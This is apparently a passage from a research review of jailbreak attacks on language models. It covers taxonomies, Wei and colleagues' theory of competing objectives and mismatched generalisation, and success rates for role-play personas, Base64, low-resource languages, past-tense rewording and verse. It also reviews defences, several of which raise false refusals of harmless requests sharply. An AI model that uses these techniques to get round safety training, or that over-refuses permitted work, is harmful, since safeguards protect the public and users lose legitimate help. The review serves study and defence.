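For *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns jailbreak papers into working code. They used it to reproduce 30 techniques and gave each technique two labels to record the difference.

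The search label describes how a technique finds its prompt. Some techniques construct a single prompt. Others generate random variants and keep one that works, or use their own records to vary the prompt between attempts. The most complex ones send a prompt to the target model and revise it based on the answer.

The carrier label describes how the request is packaged. The request may be reworded in ordinary language, placed in a context such as a role or story, written as code or equations, or scrambled so that the model must reconstruct it. A fifth category covers techniques that choose among several of these.

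Eleven of the 30 techniques have a contextual carrier, and together they use all four kinds of search. Five revise the prompt in response to the target model's answers, while four construct it once. An average over all eleven would therefore partly measure the effect of repeated revision. It would also cover more than role-play, because Fang and colleagues count requests to analyse a document, such as a crime report, as contextual carriers.

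### Several labels for one technique

Hong and colleagues address a different problem: most schemes mix what the attacker does with what goes wrong in the model. "Encoding", for example, is something the attacker does, while "cognitive overload" is a theory about the model. Their review lists attack methods and model weaknesses separately and gives each technique every label that applies.

The methods include rewriting a prompt, searching for one automatically and spreading a request over several turns. The model weaknesses they exploit include relying too much on the user's instructions, yielding to persuasion, misjudging a request's purpose because of a fictional scenario, and suspending safety judgments while playing a character. Treating role-play as a weakness makes sense because several quite different methods can exploit it.

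The two lists overlap, since one branch of the methods exploits the model's weaknesses. Hong and colleagues also warn that the labels do not show why a technique succeeds, because the researchers assign a weakness when a technique plausibly targets it.

### Where DeepInception belongs

*DeepInception* (2023) introduced a technique in which the user asks a model to imagine scenes nested inside one another. The paper compares the technique to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The technique relies on the model continuing the fiction even when the content is harmful.

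Fang and colleagues label it a single prompt with a contextual carrier. PAIR and TAP, two automated methods that repeatedly revise a prompt using the target model's answers, have the same carrier label and differ only in their search label.

When Hong and colleagues compare groups of techniques, they put DeepInception under "decomposition/intent concealment", alongside a persuasion technique and others that split a request into pieces for the model to reassemble. DeepInception doesn't split the request. Their detailed list labels it as intent concealment and as exploiting weaknesses in the model's behaviour, namely fictional scenarios and role-play, but not as decomposition. The group's name describes its members collectively, so a reader who saw only the name would wrongly think that DeepInception splits requests.

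Both classifications are defensible, but they produce different averages, and neither average is a success rate for role-play alone. Fang and colleagues average DeepInception with automated searches in their contextual group. Hong and colleagues average it with persuasion and reconstruction tasks, in a group whose five techniques had success rates from about 6% to 45% on hosted models.

The same is true of the earlier figures. The 87.4% for characters in 2023 covers nearly every prompt in the collection, whatever else those prompts contained. The 15.1% from Rome covers conversations in which a character, story, game or research excuse appeared at some point, often alongside other techniques. Shah and colleagues' rates are for characters that an AI assistant had matched to each request. "The role-play success rate" can therefore mean any of these, and two papers' rates may differ only because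 the papers counted different things.

### Families by weakness

The eight families below group techniques by the weakness they exploit, regardless of how people find the prompts. A single prompt can belong to several families, as DAN does. The weaknesses are working explanations that need separate evidence.

| Family | What the prompt does | Weakness it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and role-play | Assigns a character or places the request in a fiction | Staying in character or continuing the story can take priority over refusing |
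| Claimed permission | States that a special mode, rank or exception applies | The model cannot reliably check whether the claim is true |
| Conflicting instructions | Makes demands that a refusal would break | Following instructions competes with refusing |
| Disguise | Puts the request into unusual wording, code, a cipher or a less common language | Safety training covers ordinary requests better than unusual forms |
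| Splitting and overload | Breaks up the request or buries it in a larger task | The harmful purpose is harder to recognise |
| Persuasion | Argues, pleads or cites an authority | The model responds to reasons and pressure much as people do in its training text |
| Gradual escalation | Builds up to the request over several turns | Each step looks acceptable after the one before |
| Many examples | Shows harmful questions being answered | The model continues patterns it finds in the prompt |

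## The 2023 explanation: conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit to two faults in how developers train chat models, which they called *competing objectives* and *mismatched generalisation*. Researchers still use these terms. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) divides attacks into the same two types.

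### Competing objectives

A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can bring them into conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an implausible continuation.

In one example, the user tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model complies because the instruction is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in the text the model learned from, so the model is then more likely to answer than to refuse. In another technique, the user forbids the usual wording of a refusal. This makes the model less likely to start refusing, and once it has started to answer, its pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

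Wei and colleagues tested both explanations by changing the part of each prompt that was supposed to make it work. On GPT-4, the enthusiastic opening drew harmful answers to 22% of requests, compared with 6% for a plain "Hello!" The ban on refusal wording succeeded 25% of the time, while a reversed version that encouraged apologies and disclaimers never succeeded. Neither opening worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, so comparing them is uninformative for that model.

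### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can learn to understand a form of input without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. The main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions written in Base64, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form.

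GPT-4 gave harmful answers 34% of the time when both the request and the answer were in Base64, compared with 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the answer was. Wei and colleagues infer that what a model has already written in its answer affects whether it goes on to refuse. Asking for an enthusiastic opening exploits the same property, so Base64, the standard example of mismatched generalisation, seems to work partly through conflicting goals too.

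Later work supports the idea that safe behaviour carries over poorly to new situations. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in quadcopter navigation and in customer-management tasks for a language-model agent. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but found it considerably harder to extend the safe teacher's behaviour to new tasks than the unsafe teacher's.

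### Where the families fit

Wei and colleagues discussed role-play, conflicting instructions, disguise and some forms of splitting and overload. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) later classified persuasion and in-context examples under competing objectives. The placement of gradual escalation below is an inference, since Wei and colleagues left multi-turn conversations as an open question.

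| Family | Likely cause | How it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and role-play | Mainly competing objectives | Refusing would break character, though an unusual scene may also fall outside safety training |
| Claimed permission | Competing objectives | Accepting the user's claim competes with refusing |
| Conflicting instructions | Competing objectives | A refusal would break the user's other instructions |
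| Disguise | Mismatched generalisation | The model understands a form that safety training did not cover |
| Splitting and overload | Mainly mismatched generalisation | The request arrives in an unfamiliar arrangement, often with extra instructions to follow |
| Persuasion | Competing objectives | A good reason strengthens the pull towards helping |
| Gradual escalation | Probably both | Earlier answers make another answer plausible, and safety training may include few such conversations |
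| Many examples | Competing objectives | Continuing the pattern means answering |

DAN, a role-play prompt, exploits instruction following by giving dense instructions for playing a character, and plausible continuation by asking for answers labelled with the character's name. It is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the character, because the label at the start of the answer works much like the enthusiastic opening, which needs no character. A rival view is that a persona displaces the assistant character that learned to refuse.

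Peláez-González and colleagues added a third cause, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training includes some harmful examples but not enough of them. In practice this is hard to tell apart from mismatched generalisation, because outsiders rarely know what a model's safety training contained. Their scheme also separates similar prompts, placing automatically written personas under competing objectives but TAP, the automated method that Fang and colleagues classed as contextual, under lack of robustness.

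They also classify inserting the first words of a harmful answer into the model's output as mismatched generalisation, whereas Wei and colleagues classify asking the model for such an opening as competing objectives. Inserting the words requires access to the model's output, but in both cases the model continues an answer that has already begun.

### Thirty methods on three models

Wei and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo in April and May 2023. They used 30 methods, including direct requests as a baseline, the altered versions described above, four popular role-plays from Jailbreak Chat, and several combinations of simpler techniques.

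The researchers used two sets of requests. The first had 32, half taken from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's own tests, so the companies had already had a chance to train against requests like these. GPT-4 wrote the second set, and the researchers removed any request that GPT-4 or Claude answered when asked directly, which left 317. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data, and they tested only the three most successful techniques on it.

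The researchers labelled the answers by hand as refusals, harmful answers on the requested topic, or unclear. They did not score accuracy or usefulness, so a harmful answer with wrong instructions still counted as a success. The table gives the ASR for selected methods on the 32 requests. Each request accounts for about three percentage points.

| Technique | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
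|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Enthusiastic opening | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal wording | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 request and answer | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Role-play: "AIM" | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Role-play: developer mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Role-play: developer mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Role-play: evil confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Combination of five techniques | 3% | 94% | 81% |
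| Any of 28 techniques | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The combination of five techniques exploited both causes and did far better on GPT-4 and Claude than any of the simple techniques. It also worked on the 317 new requests, with an ASR of 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up the same idea, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

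The last row represents an adaptive attacker, who can choose a different technique for each request. Wei and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 28 techniques had worked on it, so the 100% doesn't show that anyone could have picked the right technique in advance. On GPT-4, the adaptive attacker also did little better than the combination of five, which had already succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests. On the larger set, where the attacker had only three techniques, the rates were 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

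Claude's resistance to role-play is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory. The paper's text gives a success rate of 0% for all four role-plays, although its table gives 9% for one of them. Under two of the four, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about unicorns. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play. If they are right, more training examples largely fixed a weakness they attribute to conflicting goals, as one would expect if the cause were a gap in safety training. The training did not make Claude safe overall, since the other techniques still worked.

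### Does scale help?

Wei and colleagues argued that neither problem would disappear as models got larger. For competing objectives, they pointed to what training optimises. In its reinforcement-learning stage, InstructGPT learned to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(q,a) - \beta \log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p_0(a \mid q)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x)\right]$$

where $r(q,a)$ is the reward model's score for answer $a$ to prompt $q$, $p$ is the current model's probability, $p_0$ is the probability before this stage began, and $x$ is ordinary pretraining text. The term with $\beta$ penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and the term with $\gamma$ rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. A larger model trained this way faces the same trade-off.

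That is a good reason to expect conflict, but it doesn't follow that a prompt creating one must override the model's safety training. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's full training process, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could only confirm their hypotheses indirectly.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" predicts that mismatched generalisation will get worse with scale, because a more capable model understands more forms of input. GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand requests encoded in Base64, and 91% of its answers were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to a third. However, all four role-play prompts were less effective on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had also had more safety training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

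In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of model size. They attacked models of different sizes by adding strings of text, most of them found by computer search, to the input. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. In classifying film reviews, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest, but in spam detection, a fiftyfold increase in size made one attack more successful. Among safety-trained Qwen2.5 models, larger ones resisted harmful requests better. Larger models also needed fewer examples to learn from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. Larger models thus seem to benefit more from safety training, but they still need it.

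Comparisons of released models are less consistent. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between model size and average attack success rate (+0.11). For two attacks written in readable language, larger models tended to be more vulnerable (+0.44 and +0.50), possibly because they followed the instructions better. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a negative correlation (−0.64), but it covered only seven models, so the result could easily be due to chance.

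Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, provide the best evidence against the prediction. In more than 600 pairings, they had language models attack other language models using four methods that imitate human tactics such as role-play and persuasion. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They forecast that human attackers, whose abilities are fixed, will become less effective as models improve.

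However, more capable models were also better attackers, so the advantage depends on the attacker. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability would suggest, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning. They had no direct measure of how much safety training each target had received, so capability may be a proxy for it.

Tests with human attackers have not yet clearly shown the forecast decline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used attacks from a public competition and found that capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The institute's testers needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) attributes such gains mainly to companies' investment in defences, and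 notes that the institute had still broken every system it tested.

A developer's newest model is also not always its most robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models on two automated methods. The success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, by contrast, had almost stopped working. Developers can evidently close gaps in safety training for known disguises, but this gives little indication of how models will handle forms of input that nobody has tried.

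### Must safeguards match the model?

Wei and colleagues' other main claim was that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. The UK AI Security Institute describes the same problem with monitoring models, which may be unable to process a language or encoding that the main model can.

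This explanation also has theoretical support. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof shows that such models are possible, but not how often the problem arises in practice.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) gives a reason not to take parity too literally. Its system screens all traffic with lightweight classifiers and passes suspicious exchanges to ones that use more compute. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The system includes linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe can be small and still benefit from the main model's processing, so a safeguard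 may need access to the model's activations more than it needs equal size.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one newer jailbreak evades deployed classifiers almost perfectly. It also found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of more capable models less, by an average of 7.7% for Opus 4.6 compared with 33.1% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. This matters most for jailbreaks that disguise a request, for example in a cipher or a less common language. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that these disguises often reduced refusals without producing equally useful harmful answers, and warned that this limit might weaken as models improved.

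### Explaining failures and predicting them

The two causes explain a jailbreak's result more easily than they predict it. The competing-objectives explanation fits whether a role-play succeeds or fails, since either instruction-following or safety training could have prevailed. The evil confidant prompt had an attack success rate of 66% on GPT-3.5 and 0% on GPT-4, but 53% on GPT-4 when the researchers moved it to the system prompt. The explanation is consistent with all three figures, but nobody could have predicted them from it.

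In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) call Wei and colleagues' work "concept-level theorizing" and show how much is left to predict. They applied 35 techniques to 300 harmful requests on five open-weight models. A role-play was the most effective technique on the Mistral model, with an attack success rate above 90%. A prescribed opening was the most effective on both Qwen-2.5-7B, at over 60%, and Llama-3.2-3B, at only 14%.

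Kirch and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on techniques included in their training data, but often did worse than chance on a technique left out of it. If techniques with the same cause worked the same way inside a model, one would expect the classifiers to do better on the omitted technique.

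Wei and colleagues used the theory to design new jailbreaks as well as to explain known ones, and their best combination beat every popular prompt they tested on GPT-4 and Claude. Their tests of altered prompts could also have contradicted the theory, for example if "Hello!" had worked as well as the enthusiastic opening. The two causes suggest different repairs, since a developer can add examples to fill a gap in coverage but may have to change the training objective to resolve a conflict.

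Predicting jailbreak success on a particular model seems to require measuring that model. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared 79 models by their answers to sets of questions and found that a model's position relative to the others correlated with its overall attack success rate, even when the questions were harmless. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. Neither method requires knowing whether a jailbreak exploits conflicting goals or gaps in safety training.

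## Techniques that disguise the request

A disguise changes how a harmful request is written without giving the model a character to play. The user might translate the request, encode it, write it as code, or reword it in another tense or style. These techniques mostly exploit mismatched generalisation, the gap between the forms of text a model can read and the forms in which it has learned to refuse.

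A disguised request also works only if the model can decode it. A model that cannot read a cipher may produce nonsense, answer a different question, or refuse because the input looks strange. All of these outcomes lower the measured attack success rate, which can be mistaken for the effect of good safety training.

### Less common languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. They translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand as harmful, refused or unclear.

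| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (direct request) | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the last four languages. The average success rate across those four is 35%.

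GPT-4 only partly understood requests in Hmong and Guarani. It rarely refused requests in Hmong, but most of its answers were useless. Often it just identified the language or translated the request into English. It also misread some requests, for example mistaking a computer script for a play script. Even the harmful answers were less detailed than those that a popular role-play prompt produced in English.

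Translation alone now works much less well on many hosted models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 translated requests to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with a high of 17.4% in isiZulu. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%) and none to 75 prompts in English. It compares the 9.3% rate with the 79% from 2023, but the 35% average is a fairer comparison, though the requests and judge still differed.

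The gap in refusals between English and other languages has not closed everywhere. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. Some of this drop may be due to misunderstandings, as in Hmong. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human labels, found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest.

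Marx and Dunaiski argue that poor translation is now the main limit on these attacks. In longer conversations, native speakers who corrected the machine translations and adapted to the model's answers raised the success rate by about 12 points in both isiXhosa and isiZulu. But human testers also raised it by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so much of the gain in isiXhosa and isiZulu probably came from adapting to the answers.

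#### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it without refusing. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to determine which happens in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 23 languages, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones to some extent.

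The researchers then looked at the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They averaged the activations for harmful and for harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $v$. Each new prompt $x$, with activations $h(x)$, gets a harmfulness score:

$$s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

This score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Separation was above 0.85 for most languages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the harmful prompts' scores were lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model usually refuses. When the researchers artificially raised the scores, many of the refusals came back.

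That explains how a model can understand a request well enough to answer it, and even detect that it is harmful, without refusing. It may not be the whole explanation, because *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found that the separation does get worse in lower-resource languages when the harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones.

### Encodings, code and formal logic

In spring 2023, Base64 encoding worked on a third of the requests Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4. When Yong and colleagues retested it on the June 2023 version, it worked on one request in 520, and they suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard. Anthropic's newest models also resist fixed disguises.

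A high refusal rate for encoded requests does not show that a model recognises the harm in them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The models received each request first in plain text and then with the letters replaced by look-alike characters. A language model judged which answers were refusals.

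| Target model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

*Refusal rates.*

Llama refused 99% of encoded requests, whether they were harmful or harmless. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes the two with the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Llama's gap fell from 82 points in plain text to zero when the requests were encoded, while Qwen kept a gap of 61. A test that used only harmful encoded requests would miss this difference, because all four models look about equally safe on them.

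All four models could decode the look-alike characters at least 88% of the time, so an inability to read the text doesn't explain this result. It does explain some others. Mistral could not read a second encoding at all and refused everything written in it. None of the four could read Base64, so a Base64 test would not have shown whether they refuse harmful requests.

The text around an encoded request can also cause refusals. Attack prompts usually include text that identifies the encoding and asks the model to work with it. When the researchers put unencoded requests inside this text, they found that the text accounted for the lost harm gap on two of the four models.

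Asking a model only to decode text is another way to separate ability from refusal. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) compares how well a model decrypts harmless and harmful text in the same cipher. If it can decrypt only the harmless text, it can use the cipher and is refusing to decrypt the harmful text.

Code and other structured formats should expose a similar gap in safety training, but there is less evidence for this. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tested LogiBreak, a technique that puts requests into formal logic, on Llama-3.1-8B and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%. This result covers only one small model and is weak evidence of how well code would work.

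### The past tense

Some disguises leave the request in plain English. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 JailbreakBench requests as questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any drew a harmful answer. They repeated the test with the future tense and scored the answers with several judges.

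| Target model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |

*Attack success rates. GPT-4 was the judge for the first three columns and Llama-3 70B for the last.*

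Some of the increase comes from allowing 20 attempts, but a single past-tense attempt still succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, far above 1%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the difference between the tenses. Safety training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as less harmful. The summaries of o1-preview's reasoning fit the second explanation. They often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered because the question was historical. OpenAI's input filters were also less effective against the past tense, blocking 78% of direct requests to the o1 models but only 27% of past-tense ones.

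Rephrasing a request as a question about the past may also make it less harmful. Many of the o1 models' answers were too general to be of much use to an attacker, even though the judge counted them as successes. The technique worked less well on highly specific requests, and on topics such as harassment, where the harm is evident from the wording itself.

Park and colleagues later repeated the test on four open-weight models and found success rates between 28% and 51%. The rate for Gemma-2 9B was 38%, compared with 74% in the original study. Both studies used the same 100 requests with 20 rewordings each, but Park and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4.1, so the lower figure doesn't show that the weakness had faded. Among newer hosted models, *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that o1 and o3-mini were the most robust of the OpenAI models tested, based on overall results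 across ten techniques that included the past tense.

### Tone and verse

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote 512 harmful requests from three collections, including HarmBench, in 11 tones, such as fearful, curious, polite and threatening. They tested 16 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest increase in attack success rate (ASR), from 7% to 64.5% on HarmBench. GPT-4o mini's ASR on HarmBench rose from 9% to 28%.

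These rates appear to count a request as a success if any of the 11 tones worked. Individually, the tones succeeded between 2% and 14% of the time, averaged over the models. Direct requests from HarmBench averaged about 10%, and only the curious, fearful and compassionate tones did better. Most tones therefore seem to add little on their own, and much of the reported increase seems to come from trying many versions. The fearful and pleading tones overlap with persuasion, since they present an emotional reason to help.

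Verse has a much larger effect. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 harmful prompts from an industry benchmark into poems, then sent each original prompt and its poem once to each of 25 models. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked their verdicts against human labels for 600 answers.

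| Provider | ASR in prose | ASR in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

This is the best controlled of the rewording studies, because every poem has a prose counterpart and each version got one attempt. The judges counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so not every success contained usable instructions. But they applied the same rule to both versions, so the increase is more reliable than either version's success rate.

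The paper's description of verse as a "universal" jailbreak is too strong. GPT-5's rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.1% for prose prompts to 6.1% for verse, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose. The paper also reports a 62% success rate for 20 hand-written poems, but these had no prose versions for comparison.

Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models resisted requests written in verse better, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem. The rest of their data doesn't support this very well. The attack succeeded at nearly the same rate on all three Gemini models, and it succeeded more often on the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models than on the larger (23.3% against 8.9%). A small model can also be good at refusing. Tseng and colleagues checked this for Gemma-2B, the smallest and one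 of the most resistant models in their tests. It refused between 63% and 92% of requests, depending on the technique, and its answers to the rest were about as specific as those of larger models.

#### What a poem changes

Verse fits the mismatched-generalisation account. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) points out that poetry is abundant in pretraining text and rare in safety training. It adds that conflicting goals probably play a part, because a model may prioritise interpreting the poem over following its safety rules.

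In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested which features of a poem help it get past a model's refusals. They used only Qwen3-14B, on which verse raised the attack success rate from 10.4% to 46.9%. For 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, they removed poetic devices from the poems and added them to the prose. No single device explained the effect. Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven of the 30 refusals into harmful answers, but in all seven, a milder synonym had replaced an explicit word to fit the rhyme. Putting the explicit words back into the poems also changed the outcome. This model's refusals seem to depend partly on vocabulary, and poems tend to avoid the words that trigger them.

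The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's attention, a record of which parts of the prompt it uses for each word it writes. The classifiers distinguished verse from prose almost perfectly but were much worse at predicting whether an answer would be harmful. The model evidently detects the poetic form, so its failure to refuse must have another cause.

### Repairs and how far they carry over

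One defense is to add disguised requests to the safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 requests, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other requests. When the refusals made up 2% of the data, the attack success rate for past-tense requests fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% of the data, it fell to zero, but false refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 30% of the data, false refusals reached 61%. The training worked on new past-tense requests, but the study did not test other disguises.

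General training helps less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues followed one model through three published stages of post-training. Its harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points for plain-text requests and from 20 to 46 for encoded ones, so encoded requests remained about 35 points behind.

Park and colleagues' ASGuard targets the parts of the model that let past-tense requests succeed. The researchers compared past-tense requests that succeeded with ones that failed, and identified a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) that were involved only in the successes. Switching these heads off lowered the ASR by 4 to 13 points, compared with one or two points for random heads. The researchers then learned how to dampen the heads, fine-tuned the model to refuse while they were dampened, and removed the dampening. The resulting model had learned to refuse without relying on those heads.

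| Target model | Past-tense ASR before | After | False refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

ASGuard causes large increases in false refusals, even allowing for the test's deliberately difficult harmless requests, although Park and colleagues describe it as minimising over-refusal. It causes fewer false refusals than fine-tuning with a 30% share of refusals, which raised Qwen's rate to 98.5%.

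The repair's effect on other techniques was tested only on Llama. After the model was repaired against past-tense requests, the attack success rate (ASR) also fell from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak and from 15% to 1% for gibberish strings found by computer search. These results are encouraging, but the repaired model now refuses two thirds of difficult harmless requests, and a model that cautious would probably resist many techniques anyway.

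Panda and Rai leave the model unchanged and have GPT-4.1 rewrite each incoming prompt in a neutral tone. On HarmBench, this cut the success rate of the reworded requests on Llama-3.3-70B from 63% to 14%, close to the 10.5% for direct requests. Such a filter might also help with other kinds of rewording if the rewriting model can decode them.

For low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and used it to strengthen or weaken refusal while the model was answering. This widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5. In a related test of the classifier alone, adjusting it for one low-resource language worked almost equally well for the others on Gemma, but on Llama its accuracy score (at most 1) dropped from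 0.80 in the language it was adjusted for to 0.63 in the rest.

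## Techniques that use persuasion, long conversations or examples

Persuasion, gradual escalation and prompts with many examples keep the harmful request in plain words and change what comes before it. The model can read the request as easily as a direct one, so a low success rate is less likely to mean that the model misunderstood it.

### Persuasion

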